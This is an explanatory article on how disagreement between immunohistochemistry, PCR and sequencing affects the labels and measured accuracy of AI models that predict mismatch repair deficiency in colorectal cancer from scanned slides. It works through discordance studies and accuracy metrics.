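# Reference-standard labels in AI diagnostic studies: how disagreement between immunohistochemistry, PCR and sequencing limits measured accuracy

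## What a reference standard is and how AI studies use it

A reference standard is the test or procedure whose result a study treats as correct. Papers on artificial intelligence often call it ground truth. In cancer pathology, researchers use it to build and evaluate models that predict a tumour's molecular properties from a scanned microscope slide. Without such a model, a laboratory would measure those properties with a separate test, such as immunohistochemistry (IHC), polymerase chain reaction (PCR) or next-generation sequencing (NGS). In IHC, antibodies stain a protein so that a pathologist can see whether cells contain it. PCR copies chosen stretches of DNA to make changes in them detectable, and NGS reads many stretches of DNA in parallel. All of these tests are sometimes wrong, and their results sometimes disagree on the same tumour, so a model's measured accuracy depends partly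 on which test the study used as its reference standard.

*Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, 2023) shows a slide on which the model and the laboratory disagreed. The slide held a section of a colorectal tumour surgically removed from a patient in France and stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain. MSIntuit, a model from the company Owkin, gave the scanned slide a score of 0.13. This was below the cut-off of about 0.20, so the model classified the tumour as needing no further testing for mismatch repair deficiency. Laboratory testing had found that deficiency, and the paper presents the slide as one that MSIntuit classified incorrectly.

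When a model and the reference test disagree, studies by convention count the disagreement as the model's error. A tumour's true mismatch repair status can be observed only through a test, so investigators choose one in advance and treat its result as the truth. A pathologist who reviewed the tumours that MSIntuit missed found well-formed glands and none of the tissue patterns that usually accompany mismatch repair deficiency. The tumours could be deficient but look unusual, or the laboratory results could be wrong, and the study counts them as the model's errors either way.

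*STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines the standard terms. The index test is the test under evaluation, here the AI model. The target condition is what the index test should detect, here the tumour's loss of mismatch repair. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the target condition, and it is called a "gold standard" only if it makes no errors. AI papers use these terms more loosely. *Artificial intelligence for detection of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer* (Echle, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, 2022) calls the laboratory tests gold-standard methods, but notes that they are not perfectly accurate either and that some of the model's "misclassified" cases may be errors of the ground truth method.

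*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how to specify exactly what such a study is trying to estimate, keeps the disease itself as the target condition. It rejects defining the target as whatever the laboratory test finds, which would mean the label could never be wrong, because clinicians want to know whether a test detects the disease. Under that definition, two studies with different reference tests would also be measuring different things, and a study that used different reference tests for different patients would have no single target. But a study cannot measure accuracy against the disease directly. It can only establish how well the index test and the reference standard agree, and the paper asks investigators to state that as a limitation every time.

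A few AI studies choose terms that allow for errors in the reference standard. *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* (Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues, 2025) reports "positive agreement" of 92.54% and "negative agreement" of 94.02% between its model, PANProfiler Colorectal, and standard tests. These figures are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity, the terms most papers would use. The abstract still concludes that the model "accurately determined" each tumour's status.

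### Mismatch repair and why patients need the test

Cells copy their DNA before they divide, and the copying introduces errors. Mismatch repair corrects these errors, which are wrongly paired bases and small insertions or deletions. Four proteins, MLH1, MSH2, MSH6 and PMS2, are central to it. When a tumour loses mismatch repair, errors accumulate, most clearly in microsatellites, which are stretches of DNA where a short sequence repeats many times. The number of repeats starts to vary, which is called microsatellite instability.

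A laboratory can therefore test for the loss of mismatch repair proteins or for the microsatellite instability that results. IHC for the four proteins shows whether mismatch repair is deficient (dMMR) or proficient (pMMR). DNA tests show whether the microsatellites have high instability (MSI-H), have low instability (MSI-L) or are stable (MSS). Clinicians treat dMMR and MSI-H as near synonyms, although the two kinds of test do not always agree.

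About 15% of localized colorectal cancers and 5% of metastatic ones have the deficiency, according to a clinical review by Bastin, Djedovic and colleagues (2026), *Current Status of the Diagnosis and Treatment*. These tumours respond poorly to conventional chemotherapy but unusually well to immunotherapy. The *Report from the 27th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference* explains the response to immunotherapy. A tumour that cannot repair its DNA collects many mutations, which produce abnormal protein fragments. Immune cells recognize the fragments as foreign and move into the tumour, and drugs called checkpoint inhibitors stop the tumour from switching those cells off.

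The *Annual Review of Systemic Medical Treatment for Colorectal Cancer in 2025* reports results from CheckMate 8HW, a phase III trial with 839 participants. Among patients with metastatic dMMR or MSI-H cancer, median progression-free survival was 54.1 months for those who received two checkpoint inhibitors as their first treatment, against 5.9 months for those on chemotherapy. *Advances in immunotherapy for gastrointestinal malignancies* stresses that the same drugs do little in microsatellite-stable disease. A false negative result can therefore deprive a patient of an effective treatment, and a false positive can put a patient on a drug that is unlikely to help. In earlier disease, the result also affects whether a patient should have chemotherapy after surgery.

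The other reason to test is Lynch syndrome, an inherited fault in mismatch repair and the most common hereditary predisposition to colorectal cancer. Echle and colleagues put it at 2% to 4% of all colorectal cancers, with about another 12% having a deficiency that arose in the tumour and that relatives do not share. A dMMR or MSI-H result matters to the patient's family as well as to the patient, but it does not distinguish inherited from tumour-only deficiency, so it is the first step in a sequence of tests. One PCR test, the OncoMate MSI Dx Analysis System, can serve both purposes. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in November 2026 for selecting patients with MSI-H solid tumours for the checkpoint inhibitor pembrolizumab, having earlier cleared it for identifying colorectal cancer patients who may need further testing for Lynch syndrome, according to OncLive's *FDA Approves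 Companion Diagnostic for Pembrolizumab in MSI-H Solid Tumors* (2026).

Guidelines in several countries recommend testing every colorectal cancer for mismatch repair deficiency, but not every laboratory manages to. IHC needs good tissue and an experienced pathologist, and PCR results can take more than a week. Predicting the result from an H&E slide is attractive because every patient already has one. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of 30 studies, finds that the evidence for this approach is strongest and most reproducible for mismatch repair.

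### How a model gets from slide to prediction

A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process whole, so developers divide it into smaller pieces. In MSIntuit, a first network finds the tissue and discards background, blur and pen marks. The software then divides the remaining tissue into square tiles, 112 micrometres on a side. A second network, which Owkin's researchers had trained on four million unlabelled tiles, converts each tile into a list of 2,048 numbers describing its appearance. A small third network turns each list into a tile score. A last network combines the ten highest and ten lowest tile scores into one score for the slide.

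Other models pool tile results differently. Echle and colleagues took up to 500 random tiles per patient, classified each one separately, and scored the patient by the fraction of tiles classified as deficient. PANProfiler has an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each tile.

These designs are all trained on one label per patient, the result of the laboratory test, and nobody marks the regions of the slide where the deficiency shows. During training, the software compares the slide's score with the label and adjusts the networks to shrink the gap. MSIntuit's developers measured the gap with a standard formula called binary cross-entropy. If *p* is the model's score, read as a probability that the tumour is unstable, the penalty is −ln(*p*) when the label is positive and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is negative. For a slide with a score of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 if the laboratory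 called the tumour unstable and 2.3 if it called the tumour stable (before a weighting that compensates for the rarity of unstable tumours). For the same image and score, the label alone determines whether the adjustment pushes the score up or down.

Investigators also use labels after training, when they compare the finished model's outputs with laboratory results for patients who were not in the training data. An error in these test labels changes the model's measured accuracy but not the model itself, whereas an error in a training label can change what the model learns.

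The labels used to train a model and the labels used to test it need not come from the same kind of test. Saillard and colleagues trained MSIntuit on 859 slides from 434 American patients with PCR labels. They tested it on French patients with IHC labels, adding PCR for 33 cases where the IHC reading was in doubt or the clinicians suspected Lynch syndrome. Echle and colleagues pooled 8,343 patients from nine cohorts, each with a PCR or an IHC result, and treated the two methods as interchangeable while acknowledging that they do not always agree. They trained nine models, each on eight cohorts, and tested each on the cohort left out, so every patient's label helped to train eight models and test the ninth.

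### Scoring the model against the label

The comparison starts with a two-by-two table, such as this one of MSIntuit's results on 537 slides from one of the two scanners in the French study. A "flagged" result means that the patient goes on to a standard laboratory test.

| Laboratory label | Flagged by the model | Ruled out by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable (dMMR/MSI) | 81 | 2 | 83 |
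| Not unstable | 246 | 208 | 454 |
| Total | 327 | 210 | 537 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the test classifies correctly, here 81 of 83, or 98%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it classifies correctly, here 208 of 454, or 46%. Each is calculated within a row of the table, and a patient's row depends on the label.

The predictive values are calculated down the columns. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the test's positive results that are correct, here 81 of 327, or 25%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, here 208 of 210, or 99%. Both depend heavily on how common the condition is. Calling every tumour in the table stable would give an NPV of 85%, because 454 of the 537 tumours are labelled stable. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where only 5% of tumours were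 unstable, its PPV would fall to about 9%.

Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity also vary with the patients, the tests those patients have already had, and how a study defines its reference standard.

All four figures also depend on the cut-off, unlike the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. MSIntuit's AUROC was 0.88, so the tumour labelled unstable had the higher score in 88% of the possible pairs.

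AUROC measures only ranking, so a model can fail in practice without its AUROC falling. Suppose a new scanner added 0.1 to every score. The order of the patients and the AUROC would not change, but many stable tumours would cross the 0.20 cut-off and be sent for unnecessary tests. Saillard and colleagues therefore set a separate cut-off for each scanner, using 30 slides labelled unstable and choosing the value at which the model missed one of them. Although AUROC needs no cut-off, it still depends on the labels, which determine which tumour in each pair should score higher.

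### What a rule-out tool does

A specificity of 46% would be poor for a test that settled the diagnosis, but MSIntuit is a pre-screening or rule-out tool, used to identify patients who need no further testing. Its only other output is "Undetermined", never "unstable", and patients with that result go on to laboratory testing. In the table, it would have spared 210 of 537 patients a laboratory test but would have missed two whom the laboratory had labelled unstable.

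The two kinds of error therefore have very unequal consequences. When the model flags a stable tumour, the laboratory test follows and the patient comes to little harm. When it clears an unstable one, no further test is due, so the mistake may go uncorrected. Developers therefore set sensitivity high and accept the resulting specificity. With one cut-off for all nine cohorts, Echle and colleagues could correctly rule out 2,128 patients, about a quarter of the total, while missing 22. They report the misses as 0.26% of all patients, but those 22 are 2.2% of the 1,020 patients with an unstable label, the group a miss can harm.

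Newer models lose less specificity at high sensitivity. *Deepath-MSI* reached a specificity of 92% at a sensitivity of 95%. PANProfiler is meant to replace the laboratory test for most patients. It returned a definite result, stable or unstable, for 87% of slides and "Indeterminate" for the rest. A tool used this way also needs high specificity, because no laboratory test confirms its positive results. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, states that slide-based predictions still need confirmation by IHC, PCR or NGS.

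The case for a rule-out tool thus depends on the very few patients whom the laboratory labeled unstable and the model cleared. There were two in the table above, four when the French team repeated the analysis on its second scanner, and 22 in the nine pooled cohorts. Because these counts are so small, even one wrong laboratory label matters a good deal.

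## How immunohistochemistry, PCR and sequencing label mismatch repair

Like the H&E slide, all three tests start from tumour tissue preserved in formalin and set in a block of paraffin wax.

### Immunohistochemistry

A technician cuts sections a few micrometres thick from the block and treats each with an antibody against one of the four repair proteins. Further reagents stain the tissue brown where the antibody has bound. A pathologist then examines the nuclei of the tumour cells, where the repair proteins act. The result is usually ready in one to three days.

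The proteins work in pairs, MLH1 with PMS2 and MSH2 with MSH6. Normanno, Caridi and colleagues (2024), in *Resistance to immune checkpoint inhibitors in colorectal cancer with deficient mismatch repair*, describe MLH1 and MSH2 as the main partners. No other protein can replace them, so a tumour that loses MLH1 usually loses PMS2 too, and one that loses MSH2 usually loses MSH6. Other proteins can replace PMS2 and MSH6, so either can be lost alone. The pattern of loss helps identify the faulty gene. Loss of both MLH1 and PMS2 usually means that the tumour's MLH1 gene has been switched off by methylation, a chemical change to the DNA that relatives do not share. The other patterns raise suspicion of Lynch syndrome.

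The pathologist compares the tumour cells with normal cells in the same section, such as connective tissue, immune cells and healthy gland lining. These normal cells should have all four proteins, so they serve as the internal control. *Template for Reporting Results of Biomarker Testing of Specimens* (Burgart, Chopp and colleagues, 2021) gives the reading rule of the College of American Pathologists, a professional body that accredits laboratories. The pathologist may call a protein lost only if the normal cells have stained for it. Any positive reaction in the tumour nuclei counts as intact staining, which is often somewhat uneven. A tumour is dMMR if at least one of the four proteins is completely lost and pMMR if all four are intact.

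The control fails in one rare inherited condition, constitutional mismatch repair deficiency, because the patient's normal cells lack the protein too.

### PCR

For PCR, a pathologist marks the tumour on a stained section, and a technician scrapes that area from matching sections and extracts the DNA. The usual method also needs DNA from the patient's normal tissue or blood. The laboratory copies five microsatellites, called markers, from both samples, and an instrument sorts the copies by length. A marker is unstable if the tumour DNA has lengths that the normal DNA lacks.

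Laboratories have used two main five-marker panels for PCR. A US consensus group proposed the older one in 1998. It has two markers in which a single DNA letter repeats (BAT-25 and BAT-26) and three in which a pair of letters repeats (D2S123, D5S346 and D17S250). The newer panel has only single-letter repeats (BAT-25, BAT-26, NR-21, NR-24 and MONO-27). Burgart and colleagues note that the two-letter markers may be less sensitive and less specific. Early studies also often stained for only two proteins, MLH1 and MSH2. According to *Mismatches in Mismatch Repair*, the College of American Pathologists' March 2026 guide to conflicting results, these early methods often mislabelled unstable tumours that had lost only PMS2 or MSH6. The labels in a hospital's archive can therefore depend on when it tested its patients.

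In both panels, a tumour with no unstable markers is MSS, one with a single unstable marker is MSI-L, and one with two or more is MSI-H. For panels of other sizes, Burgart and colleagues classify a tumour as MSI-H if at least 30% of markers are unstable and as MSI-L if 1% to 29% are.

Comparison with normal tissue matters because people differ in the length of their microsatellites. Zito Marino, Amato and colleagues (2022), in *Microsatellite Status Detection in Gastrointestinal Cancers*, used an eight-marker kit and found three colorectal tumours with one unstable marker, NR-21. The same patients' healthy tissue had the same alteration, so they had probably inherited an unusual NR-21. NGS classified all three tumours as stable. Several newer kits use tumour DNA alone. For testing without normal tissue, Normanno and colleagues give a threshold of at least three unstable markers instead of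 two. Omitting the normal sample can also cause unstable tumours to be missed, because a slight change in length is harder to recognize without it.

### Sequencing

NGS tests hundreds or thousands of markers instead of five, though some panels use fewer, and software interprets the results instead of a person. The Illumina panel that Zito Marino and colleagues used covers 130 single-letter repeats. The software compares the lengths of each repeat in the tumour with those in a reference set of normal samples and classifies the repeat as stable or unstable. The tumour's score is the share of readable repeats that are unstable, and the software gives no score if fewer than 40 are readable.

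Turning the score into a label requires a threshold, and a threshold set for one method does not apply to another. In *Characterization of discordance between mismatch repair deficiency and microsatellite instability testing*, Geurts, Zeverijn and colleagues (2024) used a panel of 65 microsatellites and classified a tumour as unstable if at least 30% of them were unstable. With whole-genome sequencing, their main method, they counted small insertions and deletions in repeats per million bases of DNA and classified a tumour as unstable at a score of 4 or more.

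Geurts and colleagues applied that second method to 121 Dutch patients with many kinds of cancer, who had all received immunotherapy after routine tests labelled their tumours dMMR or MSI. The 108 tumours above the threshold had scores from 6 to 343, with a median of 93. Of the 13 below it, ten scored under 1, but the other three scored 2.07, 3.39 and 3.62. The exact choice of threshold therefore affected the classification of only a few tumours.

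The same sequencing run can also cover the repair genes, which can help to explain a result. Geurts and colleagues treated whole-genome sequencing as the ultimate test, but they acknowledge that it makes many errors in long microsatellites. Whole-genome sequencing also counts repeats of two to four letters, which are less sensitive to instability, especially in tumours without MSH6. Some panels cannot detect large deletions or other complex changes in the repair genes, so a normal gene result does not prove that the genes are intact.

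### Protein presence and DNA damage

IHC detects the loss of a repair protein, which is a common cause of failed repair, while PCR and sequencing detect changes in microsatellite length that result from failed repair. None of these tests measures repair directly. They agree when a tumour has both the protein loss and the resulting length changes.

Immunohistochemistry and PCR can disagree when a tumour shows only one of the two changes they detect, protein loss or microsatellite instability. A faulty gene may still produce a protein that stains, so the stain looks normal even though repair has failed. A protein may also be missing from a tumour whose microsatellites have changed little. Rüschoff, Schildhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for deficient mismatch repair and microsatellite instability*, point out that instability increases as a tumour progresses, so PCR can miss it in a very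 early cancer. In a September 2026 review, *Microsatellite Instability and Mismatch Repair Subclonality in Human Cancers*, Hasenburg, Somer and colleagues treat dMMR and MSI-H as overlapping states.

A test can therefore give a wrong label in two ways. The laboratory may get the measurement wrong, for example by reporting a protein as lost when it is present. Or the measurement may be correct but not reflect whether the tumour has lost mismatch repair, which is the target condition. Better technique corrects only the first kind of error.

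### Causes of conflicting results

Published discordance rates range from well under 1% to 19.3%. The College of American Pathologists attributes this range to differences in assays, in how carefully results are read, and in patients. It lists technical faults and misreadings as the most common group of causes, followed by differences between what the protein and DNA tests detect, then second tumours, and then unexplained conflicts.

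**Poor fixation** can make a tumour appear to have lost a protein on IHC. Formalin reaches the centre of a large specimen last, and badly preserved tissue there may not stain. Normal cells in the same area also fade, which should alert the pathologist. Geurts and colleagues reviewed a colorectal cancer that the original laboratory had reported as having lost MSH6, although the normal cells on the slide had hardly stained either. When the team repeated the stain with its own protocol, MSH6 was visible near the surface and faded towards the centre, and a metastasis stained normally. The first laboratory had also used too little antibody. Sequencing of another metastasis gave a score of 0.65, and the cancer progressed on immunotherapy. In an endometrial cancer from the same study, the MLH1 stain had failed in both tumour and normal cells, but the laboratory had still reported a loss.

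Chemotherapy or radiotherapy before testing can remove staining, particularly for MSH6, while the microsatellites stay stable. IHC then misrepresents the tumour's status before treatment, and the College recommends testing tissue from before treatment where possible. But a pathologist cannot assume that treatment explains every loss of staining. Rüschoff and colleagues mention a rectal cancer that was MSI-H after treatment, in a patient with Lynch syndrome caused by an inherited MSH6 fault.

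**Antibody-specific failures.** An antibody recognizes only a small part of its protein. A rare inherited MLH1 variant, V384D, alters the part that one commercial antibody, clone G168-15, recognizes. The protein is present but does not stain, so IHC shows a false loss, which a different antibody can reveal. MLH1 antibodies can also cause the opposite error by leaving fine speckles in nuclei that have no MLH1. A pathologist who mistakes the speckles for normal staining will call the protein intact. Rüschoff and colleagues report that PMS2 is always lost in these tumours, so the PMS2 stain reveals the mistake.

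When low tumour content makes the methods disagree, the DNA tests are wrong. The sample for PCR or NGS mixes DNA from tumour and normal cells, and if tumour cells are scarce, the normal DNA hides the altered microsatellite lengths. Laboratories typically require at least 20% tumour cells. IHC is less vulnerable because the pathologist can see which cells belong to the tumour.

Rüschoff and colleagues describe two cancers in which the PCR label changed with the sample tested. An endometrial cancer that had spread to a lymph node had lost MSH6, but Idylla, an automated PCR kit, classed it as stable in a sample with about 20% tumour cells. The same kit classed the original tumour as MSI-H in a sample with over 50% tumour cells. In a colorectal cancer whose cells lay scattered in mucus, IHC showed the classic loss of MSH2 and MSH6, but PCR found no instability. PCR gave MSI-H only after the laboratory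 had cut out the tumour cells under a microscope and tested them alone.

A tumour can lose MSH6 and still be MSS or MSI-L, even in a good sample. The changes in microsatellite length are small and mostly confined to single-letter repeats, so a standard PCR panel can miss them. If the target condition is loss of repair, IHC gives the correct label and PCR gives a false negative, although PCR may have measured its five markers correctly.

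Results from three patients with Lynch syndrome in the Dutch study support that interpretation. All three had cancers outside the bowel, two with loss of MSH6 alone and one with loss of MSH2 and MSH6. Whole-genome sequencing classified all three tumours as stable, with scores of 3.39, 0.86 and 2.07. Two of them still shrank on immunotherapy, including the one that scored 0.86. Three patients are too few to show how such tumours generally respond, but a stable DNA result did not rule out benefit from the treatment.

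The choice of markers can also hide instability. Some unstable tumours acquire a further mutation in the gene MSH3, which makes repeats of two or more letters more unstable than single-letter ones. The newer single-letter panel can then miss instability that the older panel would find, and Rüschoff and colleagues suggest adding the older panel in such cases.

Some mutations disable a repair protein without removing the part that the antibody recognizes. The stain accurately shows that the protein is present, but the pMMR label is wrong, and the DNA tests correctly find instability. Rüschoff and colleagues describe a 31-year-old man with a colon cancer that stained strongly for all four proteins. They ran PCR because of his age, and it showed MSI-H, with three of five markers unstable on the older panel. Sequencing then found a mutation that cut off the end of the MSH6 protein, from position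 1321 of 1360. Commercial antibodies typically bind much nearer the other end, so the shortened protein still stained. Burgart and colleagues estimate that about 5% of families with Lynch syndrome may have a mutation that produces a non-working protein that stains normally.

IHC can give the same false negative when the defect is in a repair gene outside the standard four, such as MSH3, PMS1, MLH3 or EXO1, because the pathologist has not stained for that gene's protein.

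The POLE gene encodes an enzyme that copies DNA and corrects its own copying errors. Mutations in the error-correcting part produce enormous numbers of errors. Most tumours with these mutations are microsatellite stable (MSS), but in some the errors overwhelm mismatch repair and the microsatellites become unstable. IHC then shows intact repair proteins (pMMR), while PCR shows unstable microsatellites (MSI-H). Both measurements are correct, but the MSI-H result wrongly suggests that the tumour has lost mismatch repair.

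The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction, when the errors damage a repair gene late in the tumour's growth and remove its protein. In one tumour that Rüschoff and colleagues discuss, a POLE mutation had led to a secondary loss of MSH6, and PCR did not find high instability. Both results were again accurate, because the protein was gone but its loss had not caused the tumour's mutations.

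One part of a tumour may lose a repair protein while the rest keeps it. Immunohistochemistry and a DNA test can then disagree even though each result is correct for the cells examined, because the DNA result depends on where the laboratory took its sample. The College cites a study of more than 4,400 patients in which about half of the tumours with patchy loss were MSI-H by PCR. The College recommends taking the DNA from the area without staining.

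*Simple IHC reveals complex MMR alternations than PCR assays* separately tested the stained and unstained areas of three such tumours, two gastric and one endometrial. None of the stained areas had an unstable marker, and all three unstained areas were MSI-H. The endometrial tumour had lost MSH6 in about 70% of its area, yet PCR on the whole tumour found no unstable markers and would have labelled it MSS. Low tumour content causes a similar error, but here the cells that masked the instability were cancer cells.

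Sometimes the two results conflict because the patient has a second primary tumour and each result comes from a different cancer. Both tests are right, and the mistake is to attach one tumour's result to the other. This explained three of the 13 conflicts in the Dutch study. One patient had two colorectal cancers, one dMMR and one pMMR. The sequenced liver metastasis was microsatellite stable and had the same combination of KRAS and PIK3CA mutations as the pMMR tumour. None of the three patients benefited from immunotherapy. Burgart and colleagues advise laboratories with conflicting results to check first that both tests used the same sample and that nobody mixed samples up.

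Some conflicts remain after all these checks, and no available test can show which label is true. Geurts and colleagues found two tumours, one endometrial and one oesophageal, with abnormal MLH1 and PMS2 staining but stable microsatellites by both PCR and whole-genome sequencing. They confirmed the abnormal staining but found no cause for it.

### From a graded result to a yes-or-no label

An AI study usually needs each tumour labelled positive or negative, but none of the three tests by itself produces only two results. Staining can be faint or patchy, PCR counts unstable markers, and sequencing gives a score. Someone has to choose a cutoff, often before the model's developers receive the data.

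Pathologists disagree on how much IHC staining counts as intact. PathologyOutlines' *Stains & CD markers*, an online reference, notes that no good evidence supports any exact cut-off. Under the College's rule, a protein is intact if any tumour nucleus stains, while other authors require 1%, 5% or 10% of the tumour cells to stain. Rüschoff and colleagues want patchy loss reported as abnormal, usually when it affects at least 10% of the tumour. In one of their examples, an endometrial cancer had lost MLH1 and PMS2 in about 60% of its area and was MSI-H. Read literally, the "any positive reaction" rule would count both proteins as intact and the tumour as pMMR.

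In a study of 444 colorectal cancers, Zito Marino and colleagues reserved dMMR for tumours that had lost two proteins, and put those with loss of one protein or patchy staining in a separate class. The number of positive labels from the same slides varies greatly depending on which tumours in that class one counts as dMMR.

| Rule for a positive label | Positive tumours | Share of 444 |
|---|---|---|
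| IHC: two proteins lost | 15 | 3.4% |
| IHC: at least one protein lost | 30 | 6.8% |
| IHC: any loss or patchy staining | 61 | 13.7% |
| PCR: two or more unstable markers | 26 | 5.9% |

The team ran PCR on all 61 tumours with abnormal staining and on 150 of the 383 with normal staining; all 150 of these were stable. Of the 31 tumours with patchy staining and no complete loss, only three were MSI-H. That is far below the half that the College cites for patchy loss, probably because the College is describing areas where a protein has disappeared, whereas "patchy expression" may include the uneven staining that Burgart and colleagues consider normal. Researchers cannot tell these apart in a dataset that records only "patchy".

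Pathologists also differ in their readings. A second pathologist reclassified three of the 61 abnormal tumours, all from intermediate to dMMR, and none of the 383 normal ones. PCR supported two of the three changes.

Studies almost always count MSI-L as negative. Rüschoff and colleagues group it with MSS, and Zito Marino and colleagues do the same in their abstract, where they count the three tumours with an altered NR-21 as MSS. The alterations in those three had a harmless explanation, but other MSI-L results may not. *Evaluation of Micro Satellite Instability and Mismatch Repair Status*, a comparison of tests across several cancers, also records MSI-L as MSS. Its discordant cases include four endometrial and ovarian tumours that were MSI-L on the Titano kit, three of which were MSI-H on Idylla.

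In colorectal cancer, the decision probably affects few labels when the laboratory uses single-letter markers. *Microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer and association with thymidylate synthase* reports on 311 tumours tested with five such markers. The 43 unstable tumours each had at least three unstable markers and the stable tumours had none, so no tumour had only one or two.

The threshold in sequencing software discards similar information. The tumour that scored 3.62 in the Dutch study was an endometrial cancer metastasis with patchy loss of MLH1 and complete loss of PMS2, but it received the same stable label as a tumour that scored 0.05. A model trained on those labels would have to treat the two as equally negative.

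When two tests conflict and review finds no technical fault, the College recommends counting definite evidence of deficiency from either test as a positive result when considering immunotherapy, to avoid denying treatment to someone it might help. In a research dataset, the same rule would give tumours that had both tests two chances of a positive label, compared with one for tumours that had a single test.

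## How often the tests disagree and which one is right

*Comparison of standard mismatch repair deficiency and microsatellite instability tests* (Nádorvári, Kenessey and colleagues, 2024) found a discordance rate of 19.3%, near the high end of the published range. The study compared IHC for the four repair proteins with five-marker PCR at Semmelweis University in Budapest. The department tested 1,306 tumours between 2018 and 2023 and ran both tests on 703 of them, including 543 colorectal cancers. The results conflicted in 136 of the 703.

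| IHC result | MSI-H | MSI-L | MSS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dMMR | 65 | 13 | 79 | 157 |
| pMMR | 6 | 30 | 350 | 386 |
| Total | 71 | 43 | 429 | 543 |

With MSI-L counted as negative, IHC and PCR disagreed on 98 of the colorectal cancers (18.0%). In 92 of these, IHC showed protein loss but PCR did not show high instability. PCR agreed with IHC on 380 of the 386 tumours with normal staining (98%), but showed high instability in only 65 of the 157 that IHC labelled dMMR (41%).

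One of the lower rates of disagreement comes from *Analysis of Concordance Between Next-Generation Sequencing Assessment of Microsatellite Instability* (Ali-Fehmi, Krause and colleagues, 2024), which compared IHC with NGS in 191,767 solid tumours of many kinds. Several of the researchers work at Caris Life Sciences, a US company that sells tumour testing. The two tests initially disagreed on about 1,160 tumours. Review by a second pathologist resolved about half of these conflicts, leaving 590 tumours, or 0.31% of the total.

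In a Dutch study, Geurts and colleagues found a rate in between. Whole-genome sequencing did not confirm the routine result in 13 of 121 patients (11%). After rechecking the tissue and records, the team traced three of these discrepancies to second tumours and three to faulty IHC, and could not explain one. In the other six, the tumour had lost a repair protein but its microsatellites were stable. The team counted only those six as truly discordant (5%).

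### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap comes from the denominator. Ali-Fehmi and colleagues divided by all tumours tested. Most solid tumours are negative on both tests, so overall agreement will be high even if the tests often disagree about the positives. Geurts and colleagues divided by tumours that had already tested positive. This excludes tumours that are negative on both tests, but it also excludes any that routine testing had wrongly classified as negative.

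The studies are easier to compare if the number of tumours on which the tests disagreed is divided by the number positive on at least one test. Three other colorectal series report enough detail to calculate this rate. *Microsatellite Status Detection of Colorectal Cancer* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 855 patients at a Chinese hospital. *Concordance between microsatellite instability and mismatch repair protein expression in colorectal cancer* covers 502 patients. *Microsatellite instability and intratumoural heterogeneity in 100 right-sided sporadic colon carcinomas* (Chapusot, Martin and colleagues, 2002) used an older IHC panel without PMS2.

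| Study | Positive on both | IHC only | PCR only | Conflicts among all tumours | Conflicts among positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nádorvári and colleagues, colorectal | 65 | 92 | 6 | 98 of 543 (18.0%) | 98 of 163 (60%) |
| Chapusot and colleagues | 37 | 2 | 6 | 8 of 100 (8.0%) | 8 of 45 (18%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 117 | 28 | 17 | 45 of 855 (5.3%) | 45 of 162 (28%) |
| *Concordance between microsatellite instability and mismatch repair protein expression in colorectal cancer* | 64 | 8 | 0 | 8 of 502 (1.6%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

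On this denominator, even the series with the closest agreement has a conflict in one in nine positive tumours. The Caris rate also looks less remarkable. According to Geurts and colleagues, 2% to 4% of all cancers have microsatellite instability. If the same share of the Caris tumours were positive, there would be roughly 3,800 to 7,700 positives, and the 590 remaining conflicts would equal 8% to 15% of that number. This estimate is rough because a commercial laboratory's mix of cancers may differ from the population's.

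Kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, also discounts the easy agreements. It equals (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed share of agreement and *e* is the share expected by chance, given how often each test is positive. In the Semmelweis colorectal series the tests agreed on 82% of tumours, but chance would produce 66%, so kappa is only 0.48. It is 0.93 in the series of 502 patients and 0.81 when calculated from Chen and colleagues' counts. The denominator therefore doesn't explain the difference between the Semmelweis series and the other two.

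**Case selection** accounts for some of the 18% conflict rate between IHC and PCR at the Semmelweis department. The department had IHC results for 809 colorectal cancers. All 157 dMMR tumours also had PCR, but only 386 of the 652 pMMR tumours did. The two tests rarely conflict in pMMR tumours, so leaving out the other 266 raised the rate. If those tumours had conflicted as often as the pMMR tumours with PCR, there would have been about four more conflicts, and the overall rate would have been about 13%.

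How often the tests disagree also depends on the kind of cancer. Rüschoff and colleagues cite data in which protein loss without high instability occurred in 6 of 491 colorectal cancers (1.2%), 4 of 46 endometrial cancers and 4 of 19 tumours in a mixed group of other cancers. They also describe four patients with Lynch syndrome who had several tumours each. All four colorectal cancers were MSI-H, but only one of the seven tumours elsewhere was, although IHC showed the expected protein loss in every one. The Dutch results fit this pattern. Four of the study's 57 colorectal cancers had conflicting results at first, but second tumours or faulty IHC explained all four. The six true conflicts all came from other cancers. A disagreement rate for all solid tumours is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in colorectal cancer.

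Second review roughly halved the disagreement rate in two of the studies, from 0.60% to 0.31% at Caris and from 11% to 5% in the Netherlands. The Semmelweis figure comes from routine test results, although the team had excluded samples with known technical failures. Reviewing only the conflicts can only lower the rate, because a tumour whose result was wrong on both tests is never rechecked. Most results in hospital archives have not been reviewed in this way, so the rate before review is more relevant to a researcher who takes labels from an archive. For that researcher, the Dutch team's three IHC errors are wrong labels, even though the team does not count them as true discordance.

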